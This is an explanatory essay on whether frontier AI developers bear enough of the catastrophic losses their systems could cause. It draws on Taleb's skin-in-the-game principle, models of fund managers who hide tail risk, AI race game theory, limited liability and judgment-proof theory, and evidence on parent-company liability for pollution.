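# Skin in the game and AI developers' exposure to catastrophic losses

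## What skin in the game means, and the claim about AI developers

A decision-maker has skin in the game when he or she is exposed to the harm that the decision may cause to others. The essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb turned the phrase into a principle that people whose risks can hurt others should bear part of the harm. The principle can be used to criticize AI developers, meaning the companies that train the most capable AI models. If a powerful system succeeds, the developer collects the profits. If it causes a catastrophe, the developer can lose at most everything it owns, but the harm may be many times larger, and people outside the company bear the rest. On this view, developers will therefore take bigger risks than they would if they bore the whole loss.

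The complaint is that others would bear losses that AI developers risk causing, and that this makes developers less careful. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that training and deploying the most advanced systems creates risks that the developers do not bear, such as the risk of an AI system helping terrorists build a bioweapon. Economists call this an externality, a cost of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it. The second part of the complaint describes moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the loss. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that polled 272 experts, applies that term to cases where the harm falls on users and the wider community while competition discourages precaution.

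These are arguments from incentives, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) claims only that companies "may" lack sufficient reason to invest in safety, because many harms reach third parties and are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. The harm that matters most here is a tail risk, a loss that is improbable in any one period but very large when it happens. Its probability is a matter of opinion. When asked to assume that companies and governments had adopted cost-effective mitigations, the experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* still put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for all 24 AI risks, and above 10% for five of them.

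### Hammurabi's builder

Taleb's favourite illustration is the Babylonian law on builders, which is about 3,800 years old and appears in English in Horne, Johns and King's *Code of Hammurabi*. The builder earns a fixed fee of two shekels for each unit of surface. If he builds the house badly and it falls and kills the owner, he is put to death. If it kills the owner's son, the builder's son is put to death. If it ruins goods, the builder must pay for them and rebuild the house at his own expense. He must also pay to make the walls solid if they start to topple before he has finished.

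In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and the philosopher Constantine Sandis (2013) call the death penalty for builders the best risk-management rule ever. They argue that a builder knows more about a house's weak points than the client does, and can fool an inspector too, because it is easier to hide a risk than to find one. The foundation is the best place to cut corners. A rule that punishes the builder for a collapse works even if nobody finds the fault beforehand.

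They do not want the rule taken literally. They cite the Talmud's discussion of "eye for eye", which points out that a literal reading would let a blind offender injure other people's eyes with impunity. The person who imposes the risk therefore need not face the same kind of harm as the victim. The penalty can be money, as long as the loss is large enough to deter. If the penalty had to match the harm, the principle would be of little use for AI, where most of the remedies under discussion involve damages, insurance or pay.

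The Babylonian text's condition that the builder "does not construct it properly" suggests that he dies for bad workmanship, not for the collapse alone. That would be negligence, which is liability only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Horne, in his commentary, thought that the code's harshest punishments applied on the fact alone, whatever the excuse. That is nearer to strict liability, under which whoever causes the harm pays for it, careful or not. The difference is large for a technology that its makers do not fully understand, because a developer could follow every customary precaution and still cause a disaster. Weil writes in Noema that AI developers now face only the narrower kind of liability, for omitting well-established precautions that the plaintiff can prove would have prevented the harm.

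The builder also lacked limited liability, which protects modern shareholders from losing more than they invested. Someone who puts $10 million into an AI developer can lose at most $10 million, even if a court awards $10 billion against the company.

### The Bob Rubin trade

Taleb contrasts the builder with Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury secretary who joined Citigroup in 1999. According to *Skin in the Game* (Taleb, 2018), Rubin collected more than $120 million from the bank in the decade before the 2008 crash, and when taxpayers rescued it, he paid nothing back and blamed uncertainty. Taleb calls an arrangement in which one person keeps the gains from good years while strangers cover the losses in a bad one the "Bob Rubin trade".

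Other sources support Taleb's figure for Rubin's pay. Fortune (2016) cites Bloomberg Businessweek's calculation of $126 million over nearly ten years, and American Banker's *Rubin Resigning from Citi After Tumultuous Term* gives $115 million since 1999, excluding stock options. The same article puts the government bailout at $45 billion or more, about 375 times what Taleb says Rubin received.

Rubin's share of the blame is harder to settle. He attributed the bank's troubles to the wider turmoil in the financial system, and Charles Prince, Citigroup's former chief executive, told the official inquiry that Rubin had no responsibility for them, as the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. But Fortune describes Rubin as chairman of the board's executive committee who reportedly approved the bank's growing appetite for risk, and quotes notes by the inquiry's staff saying that he and Prince knew of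 its $55 billion exposure to subprime bonds. He did turn down a retention bonus in January 2008, according to Fortune (2008). Taleb's example can still hold on a fairly generous view of Rubin, because the structure of the payments makes it a "trade", and an honest but unlucky executive on the same terms would have gained just as much.

The case also shows that people in the same company can have different exposures to its losses. Citigroup lost $20 billion in the year before Rubin left, but he kept his pay. People at an AI developer likewise have quite different things to gain and lose, and the company's decisions affect many more people who have no connection with it.

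| Party | Gains if the technology succeeds | Loses in a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | A large ownership stake, control, fame | The stake and their reputation, but seldom their other property |
| Executives | Salary, bonuses, shares, standing | Their job, future pay and unsold shares; usually not the pay they have already received |
| Employees | Salary and often shares | Their job and unsold shares |
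| Investors | A share of the rise in value, with no ceiling | The sum they invested |
| Customers | A product worth more to them than its price | Whatever the product damages, less what they can recover from the developer |
| Bystanders | Indirect benefits, such as cheaper goods or better medicine | Health, property or life, without having agreed to the risk |
| Future people | Whatever wealth and knowledge they inherit | Their prospects, or the chance to exist, with no say in the decision |

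The first four rows describe people in their dealings with the company, but these people are also bystanders. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill them too, which complicates the claim that they have little at stake. In any lesser catastrophe, the people at the bottom of the table could lose the most, while those at the top make the decisions.

Taleb attacks Western politicians for intervening in Libya while risking nothing themselves. The Economist's hostile review of his book, *Nassim Taleb explains the power of “skin in the game”* (2018), replies that he had nothing at risk there either, and that the people with real skin in the game were the citizens of Benghazi, who might have died had NATO stayed away. Being exposed to a decision's consequences, then, does not give anyone influence over it. Taleb's principle holds only that people with the power to decide have a duty to bear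 some of the loss.

The rule is also harder to apply to bystanders. Taleb and Sandis present it as a voluntary bargain that needs no regulator, in which one person agrees to buy another's goods if the seller uses them too. An AI developer's customers can refuse to buy without such terms, but people who never deal with the company have nothing to withhold, so only the law or the developer's own restraint can protect them.

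### Incentive and filter

Skin in the game serves two separate purposes. One is to give people a reason to take care. The builder digs a deeper foundation because he expects to be around, and in trouble, if the house falls. In *Skin in the Game*, a short talk at Stanford, Taleb (2013) repeated a reader's story that helicopter crashes in Brazil supposedly became rarer once engineers had to take a randomly chosen flight every month in the helicopters they maintained. He gave no figures, so the story is only an illustration.

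Skin in the game also removes people who take reckless risks. A reckless driver eventually crashes and stops endangering others, whether or not the prospect of a crash ever made him slow down. Taleb and Sandis complain that economists write a great deal about incentives but hardly notice this filter. In *Skin in the Game*, a talk at Google, Taleb (2019) described it as the main way whole systems improve. Individuals may learn nothing, but bad pilots die, so the surviving pilots are better on average.

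Skin in the game deters some people and removes others. Taleb and Sandis distinguish people who knowingly exploit randomness from people who are fooled by it. A cheat who hides a risk will respond to a penalty fairly quickly. Someone who sincerely believes there is no risk has much less reason to respond, and the system removes him only in the long run, when the loss occurs.

Filtering over the long run works poorly against a one-time catastrophe. Roads can filter drivers because there are millions of them, each crash kills a few people, and traffic continues the next day. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five careless AI developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a global disaster, independently of one another, while careful ones have a 0.1% chance. After ten years, about 90% of careless developers would still have a clean record, compared with 99% of careful ones, so an observer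 could learn very little from the records. But there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of the five had caused the disaster by then. If nobody recovers from it, the disaster removes careful and careless developers alike, so no improved population of developers remains.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that falling behind competitors is probably the most pressing threat to survival for many developers, since liability for tail events is inherently rare and uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a company that delays a release for more testing and risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Commercial pressure can thus drive a slow, careful developer out of the market long before an accident removes a reckless one. Taleb and Sandis describe a similar pattern in finance, where companies with hidden risks tend to outperform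 others over short periods and their executives earn more as a result. They support this account with a formal model of the manager's payoff.

So for a harm that can happen only once, skin in the game has to work almost entirely as an incentive, and that incentive has to take effect before the harm occurs. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to build AI with general human-level abilities, points out that a liability due after an existential disaster deters nobody, because no one will be alive to pay it. It proposes that the developer hand over the money before deployment and get it back only once the system has proved safe. This does less to deter a developer who sincerely but wrongly believes its system is safe, though having to tie up a large sum might persuade it to pay for a second opinion.

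### Necessary, perhaps not sufficient

Taleb and Sandis call their skin-in-the-game rule "certainly necessary" but concede that it is perhaps not sufficient. One reason appears in a footnote, where they cite work by the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate and accept that chief executives who put too much of their own money into the companies they run can take more risk because they have skin in the game. Someone who is wrong about the odds, and stands to win a great deal if right, may see a large personal stake as a reason to press on.

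Taleb and Sandis also count reputation as exposure, since a surgeon whose mistakes become known earns less afterwards. This weakens the strongest form of the complaint about AI, that developers have nothing at stake, because a company that caused a public disaster would lose customers, staff and political goodwill. But Taleb and Sandis think reputation fails as a check when the gains are large enough to outweigh its loss, and also when the person responsible can shift the blame because nobody can see clearly where the harm came from. Both conditions are plausible for AI. The potential profits are enormous, and harms that are diffuse and slow to appear are hard to trace to one company. The second condition also limits legal remedies, since Taleb and Sandis note that charging the person who causes a harm for its cost does not work if nobody can identify that person.

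Their strictest rule is for systemic risks, which threaten a whole system as well as the parties to a transaction. Ordinarily, they say, people should have to use their own products only when they have occasion to, so the maker of a cancer drug need not take it unless he is ill. For systemic risks the rule is much more rigid, and "some decisions should never be taken by a certain class of people". They do not specify which decisions or people. They also hold that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower the probability at which it becomes immoral to risk it, and that nobody may excuse a thousand dangerous acts by pointing out that each had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending badly. Where a society cannot make the decision-maker share the loss, they advise changing the system so that errors do less damage. For AI, that would mean restricting what developers may build or release, regardless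 of what they would have to pay afterwards.

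## How a one-sided payoff rewards hidden tail risk

Taleb and Sandis support their rule with a small model of a manager who invests other people's money. He takes a share of every profit. When there is a loss, he pays none of it but loses his job. He therefore earns the most by making losses rare, and the size of those losses doesn't affect his earnings.

### The manager's expected pay

Suppose the manager places one bet per period, always at the same odds, and no bet affects the next. Call the chance of a gain F⁺ and the average gain E⁺. He collects a share γ of each gain, perhaps 20%, until the first loss ends the arrangement. (The original model also has a hurdle that a return must clear before he earns anything. Setting it at zero makes the arithmetic easier and leaves the argument alone.)

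He collects in the first period with probability F⁺. To collect in the second he has to win twice running, which has probability F⁺ × F⁺, and so on. Adding up these probabilities gives the number of payments he can expect, which approaches F⁺/(1 − F⁺) as the number of periods grows. Each payment averages γ × E⁺, so his expected pay over a long career is about

γ × E⁺ × F⁺/(1 − F⁺).

This formula depends on the probability of a loss, which is 1 − F⁺, but not on its size. The manager therefore has a good reason to make losses less frequent, and in finance one can often do that by making them bigger. Taleb and Sandis point out that the average return can fall by any amount without costing the manager anything, provided that the fall comes entirely from worse losses.

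Compare two strategies, with invented numbers:

| | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of gaining 2 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Loss otherwise | 1 | 100 |
| Average result per period | +1.1 | −3.1 |
| Expected number of gains before the first loss | 2.33 | 19 |
| Manager's expected pay | 4.67γ | 38γ |
| Expected total result up to and including the first loss, before pay | +3.67 | −62 |

With a 20% share, the manager expects to earn 0.93 from A and 7.6 from B, about eight times as much from the strategy that ruins his investors. If B's loss were a million instead of 100, he would still expect 7.6.

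### When exposure grows with success

So far the stakes have stayed the same from one period to the next. In practice a manager with a string of good results attracts more money. Taleb and Sandis therefore let the amount at risk grow at a constant rate r for as long as the gains continue, so that r = 0.1 means growth of about 10.5% per period. A larger multiplier then takes the place of F⁺/(1 − F⁺) in the formula for pay. They give these values for it:

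| Chance of a gain F⁺ | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.57 | 4.93 | 11.09 |
| 0.7 | 2.32 | 4.8 | 12.05 | 38.15 |
| 0.8 | 3.72 | 10.07 | 34.55 | 147.57 |
| 0.9 | 5.47 | 19.59 | 86.53 | 445.59 |

The table's numbers need some correction. Without growth, the multiplier should equal F⁺/(1 − F⁺), which is 9 when F⁺ is 0.9, but the table gives 5.47. The r = 0 column matches a career of only 20 periods and omits the manager who gets through all 20 without a loss, who earns the most. Including him raises the figure to 7.91. The formula behind the columns with growth also values every gain in a run at the fund's size at the end of that run. Valuing each gain at the fund's size at the time, and including the unbroken run, lowers the bottom-right figure from 445.59 to about 272. The conclusion still holds, since 272 is 34 times the corrected figure without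 growth.

Growth also increases the loss, because the fund is at its largest when the loss arrives. If strategy B grows at r = 0.1 for 20 periods, the loss rises from 100 to nearly 740. Taleb and Sandis give the example of IndyMac, a mortgage lender whose risks kept growing as long as no losses appeared, and which failed in the subprime crisis. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) reaches a similar result with a different model. In that model, fund managers can best inflate investors' opinion of their skill by taking hidden tail risk, and they are more likely to do so when they are impatient and when their skill could be applied to larger sums.

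### Why a clean record proves little

Strategy B is hard to recognize from its results. It has a 60% chance of getting through ten periods without a loss, and an investor who saw only those periods would calculate an average of +2, when the true average is −3.1. Such a record also wouldn't help much in deciding whether B is a bad bet. If the chance of a loss were 1% instead of 5%, B would be a fairly good bet, averaging +0.98, but ten periods without a loss are only about one and a half times as likely at 1% as at 5%.

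A payoff with many small gains and a few huge losses has a negatively skewed distribution, and most of its results are better than its average. Taleb and Sandis reverse the distribution behind the "eighty-twenty" rule, in which a fifth of the cases make up four fifths of the total, so that the extreme values are losses. More than 90% of the results are then better than the true average.

Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, calculated how far a manager could exploit this. Their unskilled manager keeps the fund in an ordinary asset such as government bonds and sells options that pay out only if the market moves sharply, in effect insurance against unlikely events. The premiums let him beat bonds by 10% a year until a payout wipes out the fund. He has at least a 38.6% chance of lasting ten years. Until the fund fails, his record is identical to that of a skilled manager who really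 earns those returns, so he attracts new money at the same rate. On a fund that starts with $100 million, he can expect to earn somewhat over $40 million in ten years, compared with over $80 million for the skilled manager.

Foster and Young add that investors lose their money whether such a manager is a con artist or has fooled himself. According to *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, a later version of the paper, postponing bonuses or recovering them after a loss would not stop him unless managers also disclosed their positions and strategies.

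### From fund managers to AI developers

When the model is applied to AI, the developer takes the manager's place and the rest of the world takes the investors' place. The growth version fits well because a company whose AI system succeeds gains customers, funding and computing power, which it uses to build a more powerful system. Fortune (2025) reported that Goldman Sachs estimated capital spending on AI at $390 billion for 2025 and expected more the year after. If more capable systems can do more damage, the possible loss grows with the company, much as it did at IndyMac.

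Outsiders also find it hard to inspect the risk. They usually see a model only when the developer releases it, and by then the company may be using a better one internally. The comparison with a manager who hides risk holds even if the developer doesn't understand the danger very well either. Taleb and Sandis allow that neither side may be able to estimate the probability of an extreme event. The manager only needs to know which extreme events will not affect him. Similarly, an AI developer can know little about the odds of a catastrophe and still know that most of the losses would fall on other people.

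The assumption of repeated, independent bets fits AI development much less well. If developing very powerful AI is one large gamble, the manager expects 1.4γ from strategy A and 1.9γ from B. He still has an incentive to choose B's tail risk, but a weaker one. His expected payoff from B is about 1.4 times that from A, instead of eight times, because most of B's advantage came from being paid repeatedly before the loss.

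The odds are also unlikely to stay constant. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models an 18-month "takeoff" in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The danger rises with capability and falls as safety research accumulates. In the baseline case, the total chance of catastrophe is 75%, and three quarters of the hazard (the rate at which catastrophe threatens) comes in the last three months. A developer therefore has a 71% chance of reaching month 15 unharmed and, if it does, a 65% chance of catastrophe in the remaining three months. Gan uses these figures as inputs to a scenario, not as estimates. Still, if the danger grows in anything like this way, years of safe releases are even weaker evidence about the next system than a fund's record is about its next year.

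The comparison has another gap. The model assumes that the manager can exchange frequent small losses for rare large ones, which in finance he can do by selling options. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably skipping a safety test, which saves time on every release and only occasionally lets something terrible through. We would need data on developers' behavior to know how much they do this, because it can't be derived from the model.

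### Danger that everyone knows about

Taleb and Sandis's manager hides the risk, whereas AI executives talk about it in public. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that puts the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war; *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* opens with it. In its Charter, OpenAI expresses concern about a race late in AI development that leaves no time for safety precautions, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes. In September 2026, Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026).

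General warnings of this kind do not tell outsiders what a particular unreleased system can do, so some concealment remains. Even without concealment, the formula for the manager's pay would be the same, because it does not depend on what the investors know. In the model, concealment explains why the investors keep employing him. They bear the loss, so they would get rid of him if they understood strategy B.

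If investors bear only 1 of B's loss of 100 and strangers bear the other 99, the investors' average result from B is +1.85 per period before the manager's share, compared with +1.1 from A. They prefer B even if the manager explains it in full, although the average for everyone together is still −3.1. So the argument doesn't depend on the manager hiding the risk, as long as the people who could stop the bet do not bear most of the loss.

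*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a model of companies that deploy AI agents, expresses the same idea as a formula. If a security breach has probability p and costs the company L, the expected damage to society is (1 + e) × p × L, where e is the harm to outsiders as a multiple of L. In the example above, e is 99. The company considers only its own expected loss, p × L, though that alone can make it deploy less AI than it would if there were no risk.

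*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) suggests that investors would supply only some of the missing discipline, even though a catastrophe might hurt them too. In this model, AI agents divert computing capacity from useful work, and the more they divert in total, the more likely it is that a common loss destroys part of the economy's output. Investors in AI capacity know about the danger and price their own exposure to it, but each takes the probability as given and so ignores what their own investment adds to it.

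Gan finds the same pattern among developers. A catastrophe at any of three labs destroys the commercial stake of all three, but each lab bears only a third of the harm its speed does to the group and keeps the whole benefit of finishing sooner, including a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Labs deciding together would accept another month of delay if it reduced the hazard by at least 0.25%, while a lab deciding alone would require a reduction of at least 8.3%. The racing labs complete the takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while a common rule would extend it to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%.

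Gan's calculation also shows that shifting the loss does little harm by itself. If each lab ignores the harm to the other two but there is no contest for the prize, the chance of catastrophe is 12%. If there is a contest but each lab counts the full hazard from its own research, the chance is 33%, and it reaches 75% only when the labs both compete and ignore the harm to each other. These figures depend heavily on the set-up, since Gan chose the strength of the contest to make racing labs put half their computing power into research. They also leave out all harm to people outside the labs. Including it would not change how fast the labs go, but it would make their speed look worse.

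In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies that both know the danger watch each other and can speed up or slow down at any time. Disaster can strike whenever the leading company is ahead of safety research, and would end both companies' profits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety research advances half as fast as a racing company, and that a year of racing raises a company's own profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. If the risk of disaster once they are ahead of safety research is below 5% a year, the companies cannot sustain joint restraint. Above 10%, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, either can happen. At 4% a year, two well-informed companies would therefore race, with about a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years. Fudenberg and Koh add in a footnote that restraint would be easier to sustain if companies took losses to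 society into account.

So open knowledge of a danger can restrain companies if the danger is great enough and they bear enough of it themselves. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* disputes this, assuming that the rival is already racing and that the winner takes nearly everything. Under those conditions, a shared catastrophe harms a company equally whether it deploys first or second, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision. Much of the disagreement is about whether a company that slows down can expect its rival to do the same.

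In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that can hide its progress for a while gains more from breaking an agreement to go slowly, because it builds a lead before its rival notices. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would shorten that delay. This helps when the danger is in the middle range, but not when it is so low that the companies would race even if they could see each other's progress. Gan is less hopeful about the voluntary White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, which provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. In his model, the audits could reduce the danger by increasing safety work, but each lab would gain as much as before from going faster. When he raises the share of computing power that every lab must devote to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, and the labs offset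 part of the benefit by racing harder.

### Executives who misjudge the odds

Making the manager pay his share of the losses is the obvious remedy, but it works only if he knows the odds. If he bears 20% of all gains and losses, strategy B costs him 0.62 per period on average, so he should avoid it. But a manager who thinks the chance of the loss is 1% when it is 5% expects to gain about 0.2 per period. If his share rises to 40%, he expects to gain twice as much and may find the bet even more attractive.

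Taleb and Sandis concede this in their footnote on overconfident chief executives. Public warnings by AI executives do not rule out such overconfidence, since an executive can sincerely worry about the industry and still be too confident about his own company.

They reply that chief executives still have more to gain than to lose overall, and that those who understand risk poorly are more likely to ruin themselves. The first point is a reason to make executives share losses, though sharing losses would not correct their estimates of risk. The second relies on ruin to remove people who misjudge risk, which happens too late to prevent a one-time catastrophe.

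## Limited liability and losses larger than the company

Investors may back a bet that is bad for society as a whole if people outside the company bear most of the loss. When a company causes more harm than it can pay for, limited liability leaves those people to bear the rest.

### A share as an option

Shareholders come last in the queue for a company's money. Lenders and people who have won damages in court are ahead of them, and the shareholders own whatever remains. If the company owes more than it has, they get nothing and owe nothing. All the shares together are therefore worth

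max(assets − debts − damages, 0),

which means whichever of the two amounts is larger. A company with assets of $500 billion and no debts could pay damages of $100 billion and leave its shareholders with $400 billion. Damages of $500 billion would leave them with nothing, and so would damages of $20 trillion.

Shareholders hold something like a call option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. They can keep the company's assets by paying its debts and damages, and they give up the assets if the bill is more than the assets are worth. An option becomes more valuable as the outcome becomes more uncertain, because its holder gets all of the gains but avoids the worst losses. A riskier project can therefore raise the value of the shares even if its average result, counting everyone's losses, is worse.

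Unlike Taleb and Sandis's fund manager, shareholders share in losses, so damages deter them up to the value of the company. They lose no more money if the harm exceeds that value.

### A $500 billion developer

In this invented example, a developer worth $500 billion has no debts and is considering a new project. The project has a 99% chance of adding $100 billion to the company's value and a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of harm. The company would be legally liable for all of the harm.

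| | Success (99%) | Catastrophe (1%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | +$100 billion | −$500 billion | +$94 billion |
| Everyone else | 0 | −$19.5 trillion | −$195 billion |
| Society as a whole | +$100 billion | −$20 trillion | −$101 billion |

The shareholders should want the project to go ahead, but everyone else should want to stop it. Higher damages wouldn't change the shareholders' minds, because the company is already liable for everything. The shareholders would accept any risk of catastrophe below one in six, while the project is worth doing for society only if the risk is below about one in 200.

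Victims would collect less than the full $500 billion assumed in the table, because much of a developer's value consists of expected profits that would vanish in a catastrophe. The shareholders would still lose everything. The table also leaves out whatever customers and the public gain from a success. If those benefits came to more than about $102 billion, the project would be good for society and the shareholders would be right to go ahead, although their reasons would have nothing to do with the public's interest.

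### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call someone who cannot pay the damages a court could award "judgment-proof". Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000.

In his model, a person or company chooses how much care to take. Care costs x, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident does harm L, the best level of care for society is the one that minimizes

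x + p(x) × L.

Suppose that the injurer has assets A, which are smaller than L, and is liable for any accident, careful or not. If he cares only about his average result, he minimizes

x + p(x) × A.

An injurer whose assets are smaller than the loss he could cause takes too little care, and with few enough assets he takes none. He also engages in the activity too readily, because he compares its benefits with the cost of care plus the damages he expects to pay, when he should count the full expected loss. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant, which could do billions of dollars of damage. The utility may build a plant it shouldn't, and then spend too little on running it safely.

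The AI developer has both problems. A precaution that costs $10 billion and cuts the risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.1% would turn society's expected loss of $101 billion into an expected gain of about $70 billion, after paying for the precaution. But the shareholders would refuse to pay for it, because the lower risk would be worth only $5.4 billion to them. If the best precaution available were instead free but only halved the 1% risk, society would still lose $0.5 billion on average, so the developer should drop the project. Its shareholders, however, would expect to gain $97 billion by going ahead.

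Shavell finds that the shortage of care is less severe under negligence than under strict liability, because a party that takes proper care escapes liability. For the invented developer, this raises the most its shareholders would pay for the precaution only from $5.4 billion to $5.9 billion, because taking it would also free them from the remaining 0.1% chance of losing the company in court. Under negligence, though, even a rich company that takes proper care doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to count them when it decides how much of the activity to do.

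The same shortage of assets reduces the demand for liability insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that he would otherwise leave to his victims. Shavell therefore considers compulsory insurance and several other remedies, and finds a problem with each. Requiring a minimum level of assets would exclude companies that could easily pay the average cost of their accidents but not the cost of the worst one, and no company could meet a requirement high enough to cover a $20 trillion harm. Safety regulation can force companies to take precautions if the regulator knows which ones to require, but companies that comply still don't pay for the remaining risk. Shavell also suggests making other people liable if they have assets and some control over the injurer.

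### Making shareholders pay the rest

Shareholders are obvious candidates to pay for losses larger than the company. In *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*, the law professors Hansmann and Kraakman defend a rule they first proposed in 1991. If a company owes more in tort damages than it is worth, each shareholder would pay part of the excess in proportion to their holding. (A tort is a wrong, such as carelessly injuring a stranger, for which the victim can sue without a contract.) Lenders would have no such claim on shareholders, because a bank that doubts a company can refuse to lend to it or charge more interest, while a bystander has no chance to bargain.

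Limited liability is supposed to let people buy shares without watching the managers closely or worrying about how rich the other shareholders are. Under the proportional rule, nobody has to pay another shareholder's portion, so shareholders would not need to worry about each other's wealth. The rule would also influence managers before any disaster happened. If investors in the $500 billion developer expected to pay the whole $20 trillion, the dangerous project would reduce the value of their shares by $101 billion, and the managers would have a strong reason to cancel it.

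But the shareholders would be judgment-proof too, because they couldn't pay the excess of $19.5 trillion. It comes to $39 for each dollar of shares, so someone who had invested $10,000 would owe another $390,000. The project would lose its appeal only if shareholders could pay about $19 for each dollar invested, which is very unlikely for an investor whose shares in the developer are a large part of their wealth. Unlimited liability would be much more effective for a harm of $1 trillion, because shareholders would owe one extra dollar per dollar invested.

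Two law professors published replies to the proposal. Janet Cooper Alexander argued that Congress could introduce it but a single US state could not, because of the rules on which state's law applies and which courts can summon a shareholder. Joseph Grundfest argued that trading in capital markets could move shares in dangerous companies to investors whom American courts cannot easily reach. That seems a serious difficulty for AI, since developers attract money from all over the world.

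Other proposals target defendants who are easier to find. LoPucki, in *Against Limited Liability*, would hold liable whoever controlled the company when it committed the wrong, even if they owned no shares. Victims could usually do this in one lawsuit, whereas the proportional rule would require thousands. Glynn, in *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability*, proposes making top officers liable. Either proposal would focus the threat of liability on people who can stop a project, but neither comes close to covering the largest losses. If the developer's controller had another $400 billion outside the company, victims could recover at most $900 billion, less than a twentieth of the harm.

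### What happened when parent companies were protected

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, found that American subsidiaries released 5% to 9% more toxic waste after the Supreme Court made it harder to charge their parent companies for cleaning it up. This finding partly answers defenders of limited liability who doubt that it does much damage in practice and ask where all the uncompensated victims are.

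Superfund, the American law on toxic sites, lets the government charge polluters for cleanups, which cost $43 million each on average. Akey and Appel mention three companies from which the Environmental Protection Agency claimed between $2.1 billion and $4.8 billion each. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered a fraction of its claims.

When a subsidiary can't pay, the government may try to recover the money from its parent. Until 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when it could. In some regions, a parent was liable if it controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to do so. Elsewhere, it was liable only if there were grounds to disregard the legal separation between the two companies, such as fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that a parent is liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility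 itself.

The ruling changed the law for about half of the plants in the study and left it much the same for the rest, so Akey and Appel could compare how emissions changed in the two groups between 1994 and 2003. They had data on 6,953 parent companies, and in their main calculations they compared plants with the same parent, as well as plants that use the same chemical. The 5% to 9% increase is in waste released into the ground, which is what Superfund mainly covers. The increase was about 17% among subsidiaries of publicly traded companies.

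These plants did not produce detectably more or employ more people, but they became about 15% to 17% less likely to improve their production processes to reduce pollution. In Shavell's terms, they took less care without detectably increasing their activity. The increase in pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries with poor credit scores. This is consistent with the parent's liability being the cause, since a parent only has to worry about a subsidiary that can't pay its own bills. Plants without a parent company, for which the ruling changed nothing, showed no increase.

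The comparison is a good one, but the direction of the change is more certain than the exact percentage. Companies report their own emissions, and in almost 85% of the observations the plant released nothing into the ground, which makes percentage changes awkward to calculate. Akey and Appel also find an increase when they look only at plants already releasing waste into the ground. The finding about credit scores is less secure, because within each credit-score group the plants affected by the ruling differed in several ways from the unaffected plants. Another federal law continued to regulate waste at working plants, so the effect might have been larger without it.

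The pollution cases in the study differ greatly from an AI catastrophe. The ruling protected parent companies, whereas individual shareholders already had limited liability. Managers of a chemical plant also know quite a lot about what a cleanup costs, and can expect one eventually if they pollute enough. The study supports the claim that companies take less care when the law lets them leave a bill unpaid, but we can't infer from it how much less care an AI developer would take to prevent a kind of disaster that has never happened.

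However, a rich AI developer could use the same kind of protection by putting its most dangerous work into a subsidiary with, say, $5 billion in assets. If the courts treated the subsidiary as a separate company, victims of the $20 trillion catastrophe could pursue $5 billion instead of $500 billion.

### Companies with a lot to lose

There is a good argument that this concern is exaggerated for the biggest developers. A company worth $500 billion can lose most of that value without paying any damages, because customers can leave after an accident and governments can shut the company down. Investors who paid a high price for future profits therefore have a strong interest in the company surviving to earn them, whereas a small startup has far less to protect. Most accidents would also do much less than $500 billion of harm, so the cap on liability would hardly matter for them. Some precautions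 against medium-sized disasters will also help prevent the largest ones.

The numbers bear this out up to a point. Here are the results of the same project, worth $100 billion if it succeeds, for companies of different values:

| Value of the company | Shareholders' expected gain at a 1% risk | Highest risk they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $98.95 billion | 95% |
| $50 billion | $98.5 billion | 67% |
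| $500 billion | $94 billion | 17% |
| $1.4 trillion | $85 billion | 6.7% |
| $9.9 trillion | 0 | 1% |
| $20 trillion | −$101 billion | 0.5% |

A company worth $1.4 trillion would reject many projects that a company worth $50 billion would accept, but it would still accept this project. At a 1% risk, shareholders would reject the project only if their company were worth more than $9.9 trillion.

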